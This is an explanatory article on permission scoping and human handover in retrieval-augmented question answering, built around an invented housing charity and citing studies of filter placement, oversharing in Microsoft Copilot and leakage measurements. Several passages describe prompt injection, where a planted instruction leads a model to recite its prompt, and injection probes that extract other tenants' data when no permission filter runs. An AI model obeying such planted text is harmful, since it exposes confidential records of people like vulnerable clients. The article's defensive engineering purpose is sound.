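# Permission-Scoped Retrieval and Human Handover in Language-Model Question Answering

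## How these systems answer questions and where the two controls act

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question and gives that text to a language model, which writes the answer. Facebook's AI research team introduced the method in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the method's security. Organisations use it so that staff or clients can ask in plain language about policies, contracts and case records, including documents the model was not trained on.

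Two controls limit the damage such a system can do, though neither ensures that its answers are correct. Permission scoping restricts the search to sources the asker may read. Handover passes a question or draft answer to a person who decides what to tell the asker.

This example uses an invented housing charity, with invented figures and policies. The charity's assistant searches 40,000 guidance notes, case files, board papers and staff records. Each adviser has permission to read 2,000 of these documents, or 5%. The assistant answers 10,000 questions a month. One Tuesday, an adviser asks whether the charity's hardship fund can help a client who is two months behind on her rent and has a court hearing on Thursday, and what the application deadline is.

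### From the question to the answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, and a neural network called an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The passages and their vectors form the index that the system will search.

How the text is split into passages affects the answer. A passage that is too long mixes several topics, and one that is too short doesn't make sense on its own. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built that gave a vague answer about geography and climate when asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the real reason referred to the Philippines only as "the country", so the search scored it as barely relevant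 and left it out.

When the adviser submits her question, the embedding model turns that into a vector too, and the search compares the question's vector $q$ with the vector $p$ of each passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The system keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores. Many systems then use a reranker, a second model that scores each of these passages against the question more finely and reorders them. The system puts the best few passages, the question and some instructions into the prompt, which is the text that the language model receives.

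The model then writes its answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of AI tools for legal research, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) call this an open-book setting, where the model can work from the retrieved text instead of an imprecise memory of its training data. The model still has that memory, and its answer blends the two.

Permission scoping acts at the search step. Let $R(u)$ be the set of documents that user $u$ may read. An unscoped search takes the top $k$ passages from the whole index, while a scoped search takes them only from documents in $R(u)$. For the adviser, $R(u)$ is those 2,000 invented documents, and the other 38,000 cannot supply any passages. Microsoft documents one method in Azure AI Search, which compares the identity in the user's sign-in token with permissions stored alongside each document and returns only the documents that match. The filter can run during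 the search (pre-filtering) or on its results (post-filtering). Either way, it has to finish before any document reaches the model, because once a forbidden passage is in the prompt, little besides the model's own behaviour prevents the adviser from seeing its contents. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to one authorisation tool, also places the check before the model receives any documents.

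Handover can happen at any point before the adviser relies on the answer. The software may send the question to a senior caseworker as soon as it arrives, or hold a finished draft answer until she has looked at it.

The controls differ in coverage as well as position. Permission scoping runs on all the charity's questions and depends on who is asking. Handover applies only to questions selected for it, usually because of their subject.

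### Four failures

Suppose another adviser's client had the same landlord and similar arrears, won a grant from the same fund, and told her caseworker that she was fleeing a violent partner. Her case file closely matches Tuesday's question. Similarity scores don't measure confidentiality, so an unscoped search would rank the file near the top, and the model might use it. A close paraphrase would expose her as much as a direct quotation would. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases by defining disclosure as the release *or reconstruction* of protected knowledge beyond what a policy permits.

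A system that shows users only what they are permitted to see can still give answers its sources don't support. For example, if the retrieved passages describe the hardship fund but never mention court fees, the model might still write that the fund covers them. In an example from Leung and colleagues' collection, someone asks how much a company raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The passages cover the company's year but don't mention fundraising. The model answers that the company raised no funds that month, when it should have said that the documents do not settle the question. According to the surveys that *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a memory assistant, draws on, retrieval makes such inventions rarer but does not eliminate them. The paper therefore treats declining to answer as a separate outcome to measure, alongside the accuracy of the answers.

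An answer can also be wrong because it accurately repeats a bad source, and this error is harder to spot because the answer matches the document. The charity's guidance note gives tenants 28 days from the landlord's arrears letter to apply to the fund. The trustees cut this to 14 days in the spring, but nobody updated the note, so the model still reports 28. Magesh and colleagues describe a similar error by a legal research tool. The tool linked to a real case that no court had overturned, but relied on that case's account of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

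Techniques that hold a model closer to its passages do not help with an outdated note. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) proposes one such technique and lists as a limitation that it can faithfully reproduce incorrect retrieved content. Leung and colleagues sort errors into 16 types but exclude faults in the documents themselves, so a team could check for every type without looking for the old deadline. A source can also be accurate but omit the exception that matters.

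The remaining failure is that software handled a case that needed a person. The client is due in court in two days. Even a flawless account of the hardship fund would leave her without anyone to represent her, and the adviser, with a tidy answer on the screen, might not think to ask for help.

| Failure | What permission scoping does | What handover does |
|---|---|---|
| The answer reveals a restricted document | Keeps the document out of the prompt | Little: a reviewer may notice a stranger's details in a draft |
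| The answer lacks support | Nothing: it governs what the model receives, not what the model adds | Catches some cases, if the draft reaches a reviewer who checks it |
| The answer is faithful to a wrong or incomplete source | Nothing, and it can hide the document that would have corrected the source | Catches some cases, if the reviewer knows better than the document |
| Software handles a case that needed a person | Nothing | Sends the case to a person, if something recognises it |

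The table has no control specifically for unsupported answers or bad sources. These problems need other measures, such as better retrieval, checks on the model's claims and someone responsible for keeping the guidance notes current.

### Permitted, grounded, complete and correct

People tend to ask whether an answer is "good" or "reliable", which runs together properties that can come apart.

- An answer is *permitted* if the asker may read every document that it draws on.
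- It is *grounded* if the retrieved passages support its claims, whether or not those passages are right.
- It is *complete* if it leaves out nothing that the asker needs for the situation at hand.
- It is *correct* if it is true and complete enough for that situation.

An assistant tells an adviser, "Your client has 28 days from the arrears letter to apply to the hardship fund." The adviser may read the guidance note, so the answer is permitted. The note gives 28 days, so the answer is grounded. The deadline is actually 14 days, so the answer is not correct. It also leaves out the client's court hearing on Thursday, so it is not complete. If someone corrects the note, the assistant will answer "14 days", which is permitted, grounded and correct but still incomplete.

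A model might also produce "14 days" without a supporting passage and happen to be right. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that an answer can be correct but ungrounded, or grounded but incorrect. An ungrounded answer deserves some suspicion even when it is correct, because the adviser cannot tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one.

A correct answer must also be as complete as the situation demands, but an answer that addresses every point can still get one wrong. A permitted answer doesn't necessarily have any of the other properties. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a course assistant whose filters determine which teaching materials may support a response. The paper claims only that the filters control the evidence, and the answer can still be wrong.

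Definitions of "grounded" vary in strictness. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) counts a statement as grounded only if every fact in it appears in the source document or follows directly from it, so one plausible extra detail is enough to fail. Magesh and colleagues count a legal answer as grounded only if the authority it cites governs the question, so an answer that sticks to an inapplicable case is misgrounded. Their standard for "correct" is more lenient and includes partly correct answers that do not fully address the question. A supplier's claim that its answers are grounded or correct means little until the supplier defines the term.

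### Rules and tendencies

The charity could try to protect its case files in two ways. It could have ordinary software check the adviser's identity against the access-control list, which records who may read each document, and drop any document the adviser may not read. Or it could put every document into the prompt and instruct the model not to reveal other clients' details. The software applies a fixed rule, so the same inputs always give the same result, and an auditor can inspect the code and the log. The instruction relies on the model's tendency to comply. The model will usually do so, but nobody can promise that it will follow the instruction when it answers the next question, or when someone has written a message to make it misbehave.

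*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the non-profit software security body OWASP, states that authorisation checks "must not be delegated to the LLM" and should happen in a deterministic, auditable manner outside it. The same entry says that training a behaviour into a model can be effective but is not a guarantee. (A 2026 edition has since replaced the 2025 list; Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that it keeps the category under the name "hidden context exposure".) Researchers have to measure how reliably language models follow access policies, as *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) sets out to do for database queries. Comparing two identifiers in code needs no such measurement because the comparison is deterministic. The surrounding code may contain bugs, but a tester can find a bug, and once fixed it will stay fixed.

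Groundedness is a tendency of the model. The prompt in *Copying Is Not Grounding* includes the instruction "Use only information that is stated in the passages". The instruction is sensible, but nothing in the system forces the model to follow it.

A rule enforces permissions as they are recorded, even if the organisation intended something different. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a project that copied permissions into the index along with the documents, and warns that a person who loses access may still see the content until the next copying run. *Permit* (2026) notes that some leakage also gets past a fixed rule that filters whole documents, because a model may recombine or infer information from the passages that remain.

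Handover usually mixes rules and tendencies. Ordinary software can withhold a draft until a caseworker releases it, which is a rule. The choice of which drafts to withhold may also follow a rule, such as "every question that contains the word *eviction*", or it may rest on a model's estimate of risk. In the second case, handover still depends on the model's tendencies, however reliably the software withholds the selected drafts.

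### Preventing a failure and containing it

Containing a failure, unlike preventing it, means accepting that it will sometimes happen and limiting whom it reaches and how much harm it does. The Microsoft project has an example of containment alone. Its designers gave the program that copies documents access to one SharePoint site at a time, never to the whole organisation. An intruder who got into the program would find only those sites, though the restriction does nothing to keep intruders out.

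Permission scoping prevents some failures and contains others. When the permission records are right and up to date, it prevents the search from giving the model a document that the asker may not read. It can at best contain most other failures. If someone plants an instruction in a document (prompt injection) and the model responds by reciting its whole prompt to the adviser, the retrieved passages it reveals are ones she could have opened herself. If a team leaves a mistaken note in a private folder, the note can mislead only the people with access to that folder. But every adviser can read the hardship fund note, so permission scoping lets its wrong deadline through to all of them.

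Handover has a person review selected drafts before they reach the asker. The model can still write a false sentence, and the reviewer may miss it. Handover has no effect on answers that are not selected. If one in a hundred of the invented charity's answers were wrong, that would be 100 wrong answers a month, and handover could stop only those among the drafts sent to the caseworker.

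## Deciding who may read what before documents are indexed

Permission scoping assumes that $R(u)$, the set of documents a user may read, is already defined. The organisation must decide what belongs in that set before building an index. It can draw up one short list of approved sources and let everyone search all of it, or copy each user's permissions from the systems that hold the documents.

### One list for everyone, or each user's own permissions

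An approved list is easy to check. One person can read all of it, and a tester needs only one account because every user searches the same documents. A mistake in a forgotten folder's settings does no harm if the folder isn't on the list. The method suits public information. For example, GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, draws on guidance that anyone can read.

The drawback is that every user must be entitled to read everything on the list. The invented charity might approve 600 guidance notes and policies (again an invented figure). Its assistant could then explain the hardship fund, but it couldn't tell the adviser whether Tuesday's client had a grant last year, because that is in the client's case file. Case files can't go on a list that all advisers share.

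Per-user permissions allow the case files to be indexed. In Microsoft's project with SharePoint, its system for storing and sharing documents, a program looks up which people and groups may open each document, including any access inherited from the folders above it, and stores this beside the text in the index. It stores permanent identity numbers because names and email addresses change. What each user can retrieve then depends on thousands of settings that many people made over many years, usually without a search engine in mind.

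An organisation can also apply both methods at once. If $A$ is the set of documents in approved sources, user $u$ searches only

$$S(u)=A\cap R(u)$$

Microsoft has offered something close to this for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant that answers from an organisation's files, emails and chats. Microsoft's help page *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes a setting of the same name that lets an administrator choose up to 100 SharePoint sites for Copilot and company-wide search, while each site's own permissions still apply. The page gives the example of a fictional company with a little-known budgeting site whose owner never set its permissions properly. When Alex, who works in marketing, asks Copilot about budgets, it answers from that site. If the administrator turns the setting on and leaves the site off the list, Copilot no longer uses the site to answer Alex's question.

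Even with the setting on, Copilot can still use files that a user created, viewed or received directly, and files from sites the user often visits, up to the most recent 2,000 items. If Alex had opened a budgeting file the week before, Copilot could still have quoted it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Announces Restricted SharePoint Search* (2024), a post on a blog for administrators, also objected that the limit of 100 sites shuts out most sites in all but small organisations. The writer's own small organisation had more than 400 sites.

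Microsoft is now withdrawing the setting. According to Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026), organisations could not newly adopt it after 31 July 2026, and it stops working after 31 January 2027. With the recommended replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, administrators flag the sites that Copilot should not find, and everything else stays searchable. A site they forget to flag therefore stays searchable, whereas a site left off the old setting's approved list stays hidden. Microsoft will not convert the old lists, and it warns that hidden content may become discoverable if an organisation does nothing.

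The replacement closes one of the gaps. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that Copilot and search would no longer show recently opened files from a flagged site. A team that builds its own index can still use an approved list and has good reason to start with one.

### Copied permissions repeat the original mistakes

Let $I(u)$ be the documents that the organisation *intends* user $u$ to read. Oversharing is the set $R(u)\setminus I(u)$, the documents that the records allow her to open but the organisation does not intend her to read.

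Suppose that before the invented charity reviewed its permissions, the adviser could open 2,300 documents instead of 2,000. The extra 300 were staff disciplinary records. A manager had shared their folder with the "All staff" group to get a colleague past a login problem, and then forgot about it. Software that copies the charity's permissions will copy this mistake too, and the search filter will then pass a colleague's disciplinary history to the model, even though every component is working as designed. No filter can catch the mistake, because $I(u)$ isn't recorded anywhere.

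Copilot has the same weakness on a far larger scale. It runs as the signed-in user and draws only on material that user already has permission to view. John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through sites shared with the whole company, public links and groups that nobody has reviewed in years.

Most of these documents were hard to find before. An employee who wanted to know about planned redundancies had to guess where the file might be and open folder after folder, and few people bothered. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems relied on this effort to deter curious people, but that it doesn't limit software. An employee using an assistant can also come across such a file without looking for it. In the comedy sketch that prompted John's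 article, a woman asks Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Bargury says his company has seen many real cases of assistants revealing material to employees who should not have had it. This is evidence that the problem occurs, but little evidence of how often, because he gives no count and Zenity sells monitoring for such systems.

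In its deployment guidance for Copilot, Microsoft calls oversharing "one of the most common risks" that organisations face and sets out a remedy in three phases: an optional pilot, deployment and continuing operation. Microsoft makes customers responsible for correcting permissions, which is reasonable because only they know who should read what.

It is less certain how much of this work organisations do. CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports a survey of 279 IT, security and infrastructure decision-makers, 86% of them in the United States. CoreView paid for the research and sells a product for cleaning up SharePoint permissions. The survey found that 66% of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it would expose confidential SharePoint data. It also found that 63% put off or limit reviews of who has access to what because the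 reviews take too long, and 46% struggle to get employees to complete them.

The headline figure combines delays with cancellations, so a company that waited a month counts the same as one that gave up. Paid Copilot seats rose from 15 million to 20 million in a single quarter, by Microsoft's own count, so many organisations were going ahead. According to CoreView's release, 73% are concerned that AI is already surfacing sensitive information internally, but Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, gives 73% as the share of *delaying* organisations that blamed this concern for the delay. In either version, the survey measures concern rather than actual leaks. The finding about skipped reviews is more useful because respondents were describing their own routine, though it also favours what CoreView sells.

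### A rule about reading and a rule about processing

An organisation may want to keep a document away from the assistant even when the person asking is free to read it. In Microsoft 365, an author can attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to an email or file, and an administrator can set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. If $P$ is the material that the assistant may process, the scope becomes

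$$S(u)=A\cap R(u)\cap P$$

In early 2026 this last term failed. Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential from users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, although their organisations had policies to prevent it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes the fault, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324. Customers first reported it on 21 January. Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. The fault does not appear to have affected emails in other folders.

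The post's writer then tested the policy by sending a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny", labelling it confidential and asking Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. His organisation had already received the fix, so the test shows how the policy behaves when it works.

In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said, "This did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." The company said its access controls remained intact but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* called the defence true but irrelevant, since the policies concerned what the AI could process and nobody had questioned the user's clearance.

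Both are right about the rule they have in mind. The people concerned had written these emails, so $R(u)$ was correct throughout. But the fault put material into $P$ that the organisation had taken out, which was a failure even though access control worked.

The breach can still matter when the reader already knows the contents. For example, an adviser at the invented charity emails a refuge the new address of the client who fled a violent partner, and labels the message confidential. On Friday she asks the assistant to summarise her week for a colleague who will cover her cases. The address appears halfway down the summary, and she forwards it without noticing. She was entitled to read the address, but the charity had set the rule to keep it out of generated text.

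A team therefore has to test its processing rules separately from its permissions, and everywhere labelled material collects. Office 365 for IT Pros remarks that the Sent Items folder seems easy to check. The number of processing rules is also growing. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) announces one that keeps Copilot from using emails from outside or untrusted domains, even though the recipient can still open them.

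### Admitting sources one at a time

Cleaning up every permission in an organisation can take years, and few organisations would finish before they wanted to launch. An approved list reduces the work because the only overshared documents the assistant can retrieve are those in approved sources, $A\cap(R(u)\setminus I(u))$. A team can therefore review and admit one source at a time.

1. List the sources. The list should cover every site, shared drive and mailbox that someone might want to search, with a note of what each holds and roughly who can open it. In Microsoft 365, Microsoft provides reports that pick out sites with potentially overshared or sensitive content. The charity would also list the places it has no plans to index, because someone will propose them later.

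2. Name an owner for each source. The owner has to be a person who knows the contents well enough to say who should read them, since $I(u)$ exists only in the heads of such people. The IT department can report that "All staff" may open a folder, but it usually can't tell whether that was the idea. A source without an owner stays out.

3. Review broad groups and public links. The owner looks at who belongs to each large group today and which documents those people should not see, then removes any link that works for anyone who holds it. Links that work for the whole company need a decision as well. Microsoft recommends them, from its own deployment, as an alternative to making employees grant access to large groups. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (2026) warns that such links automatically make the information available to Copilot. Whatever the owner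 changes, the change belongs in the source system. If someone corrects only the index, the next copying run will bring the mistake back.

4. Exclude what should not be searchable. Salaries, board minutes and draft personnel policies are the usual candidates, and Office 365 for IT Pros advises hiding a site whenever there is doubt, because an administrator can always restore it. Labels can exclude single files from a site that is otherwise useful. Hiding a site does not lock it. As Orchestry, a vendor of Microsoft 365 management tools, points out, anyone with permission can still go to the site directly, so an overshared folder needs its permissions corrected even after it has disappeared from search. Site administrators can also reverse the exclusion, and someone should coach them to ask first.

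5. Admit the sources one by one. Granting the indexing program one site at a time, as in Microsoft's SharePoint project, makes each admission a deliberate act with a record behind it. A few pilot users should then put real questions to the assistant. Someone with an ordinary adviser's account should also search for "salary", "disciplinary" and "redundancy" and look at what comes back. If the charity had done this with its personnel site, the 300 invented records would have surfaced within minutes.

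6. Set a date for the next review. People change jobs, groups grow, and a folder that held templates in March may hold grievances by June. The owner's name and the date belong on the same list as the source, and a source whose date passes without a review should drop out of the index until someone does the work. Without some such penalty the charity would probably join the 63% in CoreView's survey.

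In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Bargury says that keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach is "like playing a game of Whac-a-Mole". He wants organisations to assume that agents will find it and to concentrate on detecting this quickly. His objection is strongest for agents that work on a user's own computer and can open whatever the user can. The charity's assistant can search only what somebody has put in its index, so the charity can keep a folder out of reach by not indexing it. Monitoring would still help with indexed sources, where an owner may have missed something sensitive.

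## Enforcing permissions inside the search

Once the charity admits a source, the search must apply that source's permissions to every question. Suppose someone has corrected the permissions on the shared disciplinary folder, so the adviser can again read only 2,000 of the 40,000 documents (all the charity's figures are invented).

### From sign-in to search results

The software first identifies the user. It should rely on a token (a signed statement of the user's identity) issued by the organisation's sign-in service, and never on the question, because anybody can type "I am the director".

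Azure AI Search can use an identity in two ways. With security filters, the charity's application sends the search a piece of text, such as the adviser's identity number, and the search returns only documents whose access-control lists contain the same text. This works with any sign-in system, but the search cannot check that the application sent the right number. The second way is the token comparison mentioned earlier, which Microsoft still offers only as a preview. The application attaches the adviser's own token to the query, and Azure also checks that the application itself may read the index. With this method, the charity's programmers write less permission code, so they have fewer chances to make a mistake.

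The check also has to run on a machine that the user doesn't control. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested an open-source system called OGX with its permission filter on and off, and with either the server or the user's own program running the search. The filter blocked every leak in both places, but on the user's side this depended on the program calling the filtered search. Someone who tampered with the program could call the unfiltered one.

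Access-control lists often name groups such as "North team" instead of individuals, so the software must next work out which groups the adviser belongs to. If $G(u)$ is the set of user $u$'s groups, counting the user as a group of one, and $D(g)$ is the set of documents that group $g$ may read, then

$$R(u)=\bigcup_{g\in G(u)} D(g)$$

Folders complicate this because documents inherit access from them. OpenFGA stores such relations as separate facts. In an example from its documentation, Beth may view the engineering folder, so OpenFGA infers that she may view the three documents in it. Carl may view only the roadmap. Because $R(u)$ is a union, the adviser can still read a document after being removed from one group if another of her groups has access to it.

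An access-control list belongs to a document, but the search returns passages, so software that splits a case file into twelve passages must attach the file's list to each one. Some passages will end up without a list, perhaps because a file conversion failed, and the team has to decide whether the search should return them. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting these systems, reports its own test of this. With complete lists, the filter blocked unauthorised documents. When 12.5% of the lists were missing and the search let documents without lists through, the models again copied protected text word for word, at rates of 9.4% to 12.5%. The safer default is to withhold any passage without a list. This will hide some useful guidance, but the team can expect to hear about it because advisers complain when a note is missing. They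 may never report seeing a stranger's file.

After the search has applied the lists, the software records who asked, which groups they belonged to, which version of the permissions applied and which passages went to the model. Without the groups and the version, an auditor can see that the adviser received a case file in March but not whether the adviser had permission to see it at the time. The log should hold passage identifiers instead of text, or it becomes another store of confidential case notes.

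### Where to put the permission check

With pre-filtering, the search considers only permitted passages. OpenFGA's version retrieves a list of every document the user may read and passes it to the vector database as a filter. For the adviser, that list contains 2,000 identifiers. This approach suits users who have access to few documents. For a director who may read nearly everything, the software would have to compile a very long list just to exclude a small share of the documents.

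Post-filtering ranks the whole index, then removes the results the user isn't allowed to see. OpenFGA, which can check many documents in one request, describes this as the most common approach. Post-filtering works well for the director but badly for the adviser.

To see why, suppose that the adviser may read a share $s=0.05$ of the passages, that permission is independent of relevance, and that the search returns $k=10$ passages before filtering. The expected number left is

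$$ks=10\times0.05=0.5$$

and the chance that none is left is

$$(1-s)^k=0.95^{10}\approx0.60$$

So for about 60% of her questions, the model would receive nothing. OpenFGA advises fetching two to three times as many candidates as needed. With 30 candidates, the adviser would get 1.5 permitted passages on average, and the chance of getting none would still be 21%. The software would have to fetch 200 candidates to get ten permitted passages on average, and about 310 to have a 95% chance of getting at least ten.

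A passage's relevance to a question is usually related to whether the adviser may read it. For a question about a client two months behind on her rent, the hardship fund's guidance note should rank near the top, and every adviser can read it. But the question also resembles thousands of case files from other advisers, which this adviser can't read. Passages from one document share its permissions, so a single forbidden file can take up several of the ten places in the results.

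Arceo and Narsing measured the loss with synthetic data. They fetched five times as many passages as they needed, filtered them, and calculated recall, the share of the five best permitted passages that the search found. Recall was 100% in a collection of 100 passages, 10% in one of 1,000, 1% in one of 10,000 and 0.2% in one of 50,000. No forbidden passage got through at any size. Recall may not fall at the same rate in a real collection, but a team that tests post-filtering on a small sample could easily miss the problem.

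A third method builds a separate index for each group. Searches are fast because they never touch a forbidden passage, but each index needs its own copy of any document the groups share. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) found in *HoneyBee* that one index per role took 27 times the storage of a single shared index. Separate indexes for individual users or combinations of roles could multiply storage by more than 50 and still make queries less than twice as fast. The charity would also have to update or delete every copy whenever a document changed.

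The last method is a live check, in which the software queries the source system to confirm that the adviser may currently open each candidate. It is the only one of the four that doesn't rely on copied permissions. OpenFGA's check is live only against its own records, so when the documents are in SharePoint or Google Drive, a separate program has to keep those records matched to the permissions there.

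| Method | Leakage | Speed | Storage | Missed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | None, if the copied permissions are right and current | Depends on how the index handles narrow filters | A list for each passage | Few with an exact search, more with an approximate one |
| Post-filtering | None in the prompt, if the check always runs | A quick search plus a check on each candidate | One index | Many, if the user may read little |
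| Separate indexes | None, if every copy is in the right index | Fast | Up to 27 times as much for one index per role in HoneyBee's tests | Few |
| Live check | None in the prompt, even just after someone loses access | Slowest, because it waits for the source system | One index | As many as post-filtering, if used alone |

The methods can be combined. The best arrangement for the charity is probably to pre-filter with copied permissions and then run a live check on the ten passages that remain. The adviser waits for only ten checks, and most of the passages will pass.

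### Why fast searches miss permitted passages

Pre-filtering would not worsen the results if the search compared the question with every permitted passage. Large vector databases usually use an approximate search to avoid making all those comparisons, and narrow filters interfere with that search.

A common type of index, the hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph, links each vector to a few similar ones, often 16. The search enters the graph and repeatedly moves to neighbours that are closer to the question, keeping a list of the best candidates so far. It looks at only a small part of the collection but usually finds most of the nearest passages.

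A filter can disrupt this in two ways. If the search cannot pass through forbidden vectors, it can get stuck. For example, if a vector has 16 links and each has a 5% chance of leading to a permitted vector, it has on average 0.8 usable neighbours. If the search passes through forbidden vectors and discards them later, they fill up the candidate list.

Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculate how much longer the list must be to make up for this. Their inflation factor is the number of vectors in the index divided by the number the user may read, rounded up. Treating each of the charity's documents as one vector gives

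$$\lambda=\left\lceil\frac{40{,}000}{2{,}000}\right\rceil=20$$

The list usually holds five to ten times as many candidates as the search needs to return, which is 50–100 for ten results. Here it would grow to 1,000–2,000, and in the paper's cost model the main part of the search time grows in proportion to the list's length. If nobody lengthens the list, the search stays fast but misses permitted passages without reporting an error, and the model answers from weaker evidence.

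Specialised indexes make permission-filtered search faster. Zhong and colleagues' HoneyBee divides documents into overlapping partitions according to which roles may read them, and copies some documents to avoid searching mixed partitions. It ran up to six times faster than filtering on a shared index and used 1.4 times the storage. Han and colleagues start from smaller blocks, each containing documents that exactly the same roles may read, and copy or merge blocks within a storage limit. Their system first searches groups where the user may read everything, then searches a mixed group more deeply only if that might find closer matches than it already has. In tests where each query used a single role, they report speeds 8.7 to 42.6 times HoneyBee's. Both teams tested their own systems, so a buyer should expect smaller gains.

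Han and colleagues also found that a shared index with a filter is more efficient for users who are allowed to read most of the collection, and that comparing the question with every vector is faster when a group is small. Given the second finding, the charity may not need the specialised indexes. If each document has ten passages, the adviser's 2,000 documents contain 20,000 passages. A modern processor can easily compare a question with all of them, so the search doesn't miss any.

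### What the leakage figures count

Liu and colleagues conclude from research on access control that late permission checks are far riskier than early ones. They report that in a 2026 study by Namboothiri, retrieving first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. They contrast this with two studies in which, they say, enforcing permissions inside the database eliminated leakage between tenants (the separate customers or departments that share a system), but the three studies counted different things.

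The 86.1% figure is the share of queries in which the search *retrieved* forbidden passages. Every post-filter retrieves forbidden passages and then removes them, so it fails this measure even if none of them reaches the model. The strict measure fits Namboothiri's principle, Authorization-First Retrieval, under which permissions determine which passages can be candidates. One reason to be this strict is that a log or a faulty component can pick up retrieved passages before the filter removes them. Still, the figure doesn't measure how likely a user is to read something forbidden. Liu and colleagues report leaks in the answers separately, at 41.3% and 29.5%, detected by matching keywords. These leaks are more alarming, because a working filter would have kept the restricted text out of the prompt.

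Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, counted data leaks between tenants. When application code did the filtering, two of 1,000 queries (0.2%) leaked data. When the PostgreSQL database did the filtering, none did. The leaks came from a simulated bug in the application's filter, so they show that such a bug leaks data, but not how often real filters have one.

Budigi and Sirigiri argue that nobody can forget a filter that the database itself applies, but the permission condition in their printed query is a line that the programmer has to include, and another programmer could leave it out of the next query. PostgreSQL's row-level security attaches the rule to the table instead, so ordinary queries can't skip it.

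Arceo and Narsing counted the share of probes that returned at least one forbidden passage, where a probe was a question from one tenant about another's documents. They created three tenants with 100 documents each and ran 300 probes in each set-up. Without the filter, 98% to 100% of the probes leaked. With it, none did. (Liu and colleagues' appendix gives the starting rate as 80%, but that figure comes from a separate set of 90 prompt-injection probes.)

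This study provides weak support for moving the permission check into the database. The tests used sqlite-vec, a small vector database that cannot apply a permission filter during its search. OGX checked access to the collection before the search and filtered the passages afterwards. This late filter leaked nothing, but it caused the loss of recall described above.

Together, the three studies support the narrower rule that the permission check must finish before anything reaches the model and that every query should have to pass through it. Row-level security is a good way to make every query pass through the check, but it doesn't guarantee that the check happens before the search. Zhong and colleagues used it as their example of *post-filtering*, because PostgreSQL searched the shared vector index first and then applied the permissions to the results. Post-filtering keeps forbidden passages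 inside the database but can miss permitted ones. Budigi and Sirigiri report leakage and speed for their PostgreSQL design but not recall, so their results don't show whether it also misses permitted passages.

### Why a model should not be the gatekeeper

Access-control lists are often incomplete, so some systems use a language model to judge whether a passage is suitable for the person asking. ARBITER, a 2025 system, used AI to filter material by the user's role. Liu and colleagues report that it was right on 85% of 389 queries. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its positive decisions that were right with the share of true positives it found, was 0.89. That was much better than having no filter (0.32 to 0.43) but worse than a simple fixed filter (0.93 to 0.94). At 85% accuracy, it would make about 1,500 wrong decisions on the charity's invented volume of 10,000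 questions a month, some revealing documents the adviser may not read and others hiding documents the adviser may read.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* gave language models written policies about which database tables and columns each role could use. The models had to answer permitted requests and refuse the rest. Fewer forbidden requests got through when a second step checked each proposed query against the policy. Longer and more complex policies made every design less reliable, which is discouraging for an organisation with thousands of folder settings.

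A model's decision can also depend on how someone words the question. Liu and colleagues describe a filter meant to stop confidential questions from reaching an outside model. It caught 99% of them in the main test but only 74% when the questions didn't name the project. People could leave out the name without trying to evade the filter. Arceo and Narsing tested deliberate attacks, using 90 probes that contained injected instructions. Between 62% and 80% of the probes retrieved another tenant's data without a permission filter, and none did with one. The permission filter didn't interpret the instructions, so they had no effect on it.

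*Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes a gate between the assistant and the document store. The gate applies a policy written by an accountable authority and never reads the text of the request. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) also keeps the access decision outside the model, but allows AI to help people write and review the policy.

The charity could still use a model as an extra filter after the permission check, as long as the model can only remove passages. Its mistakes could hide useful passages but not release forbidden ones. The filter might catch a disciplinary letter that someone saved in the wrong folder.

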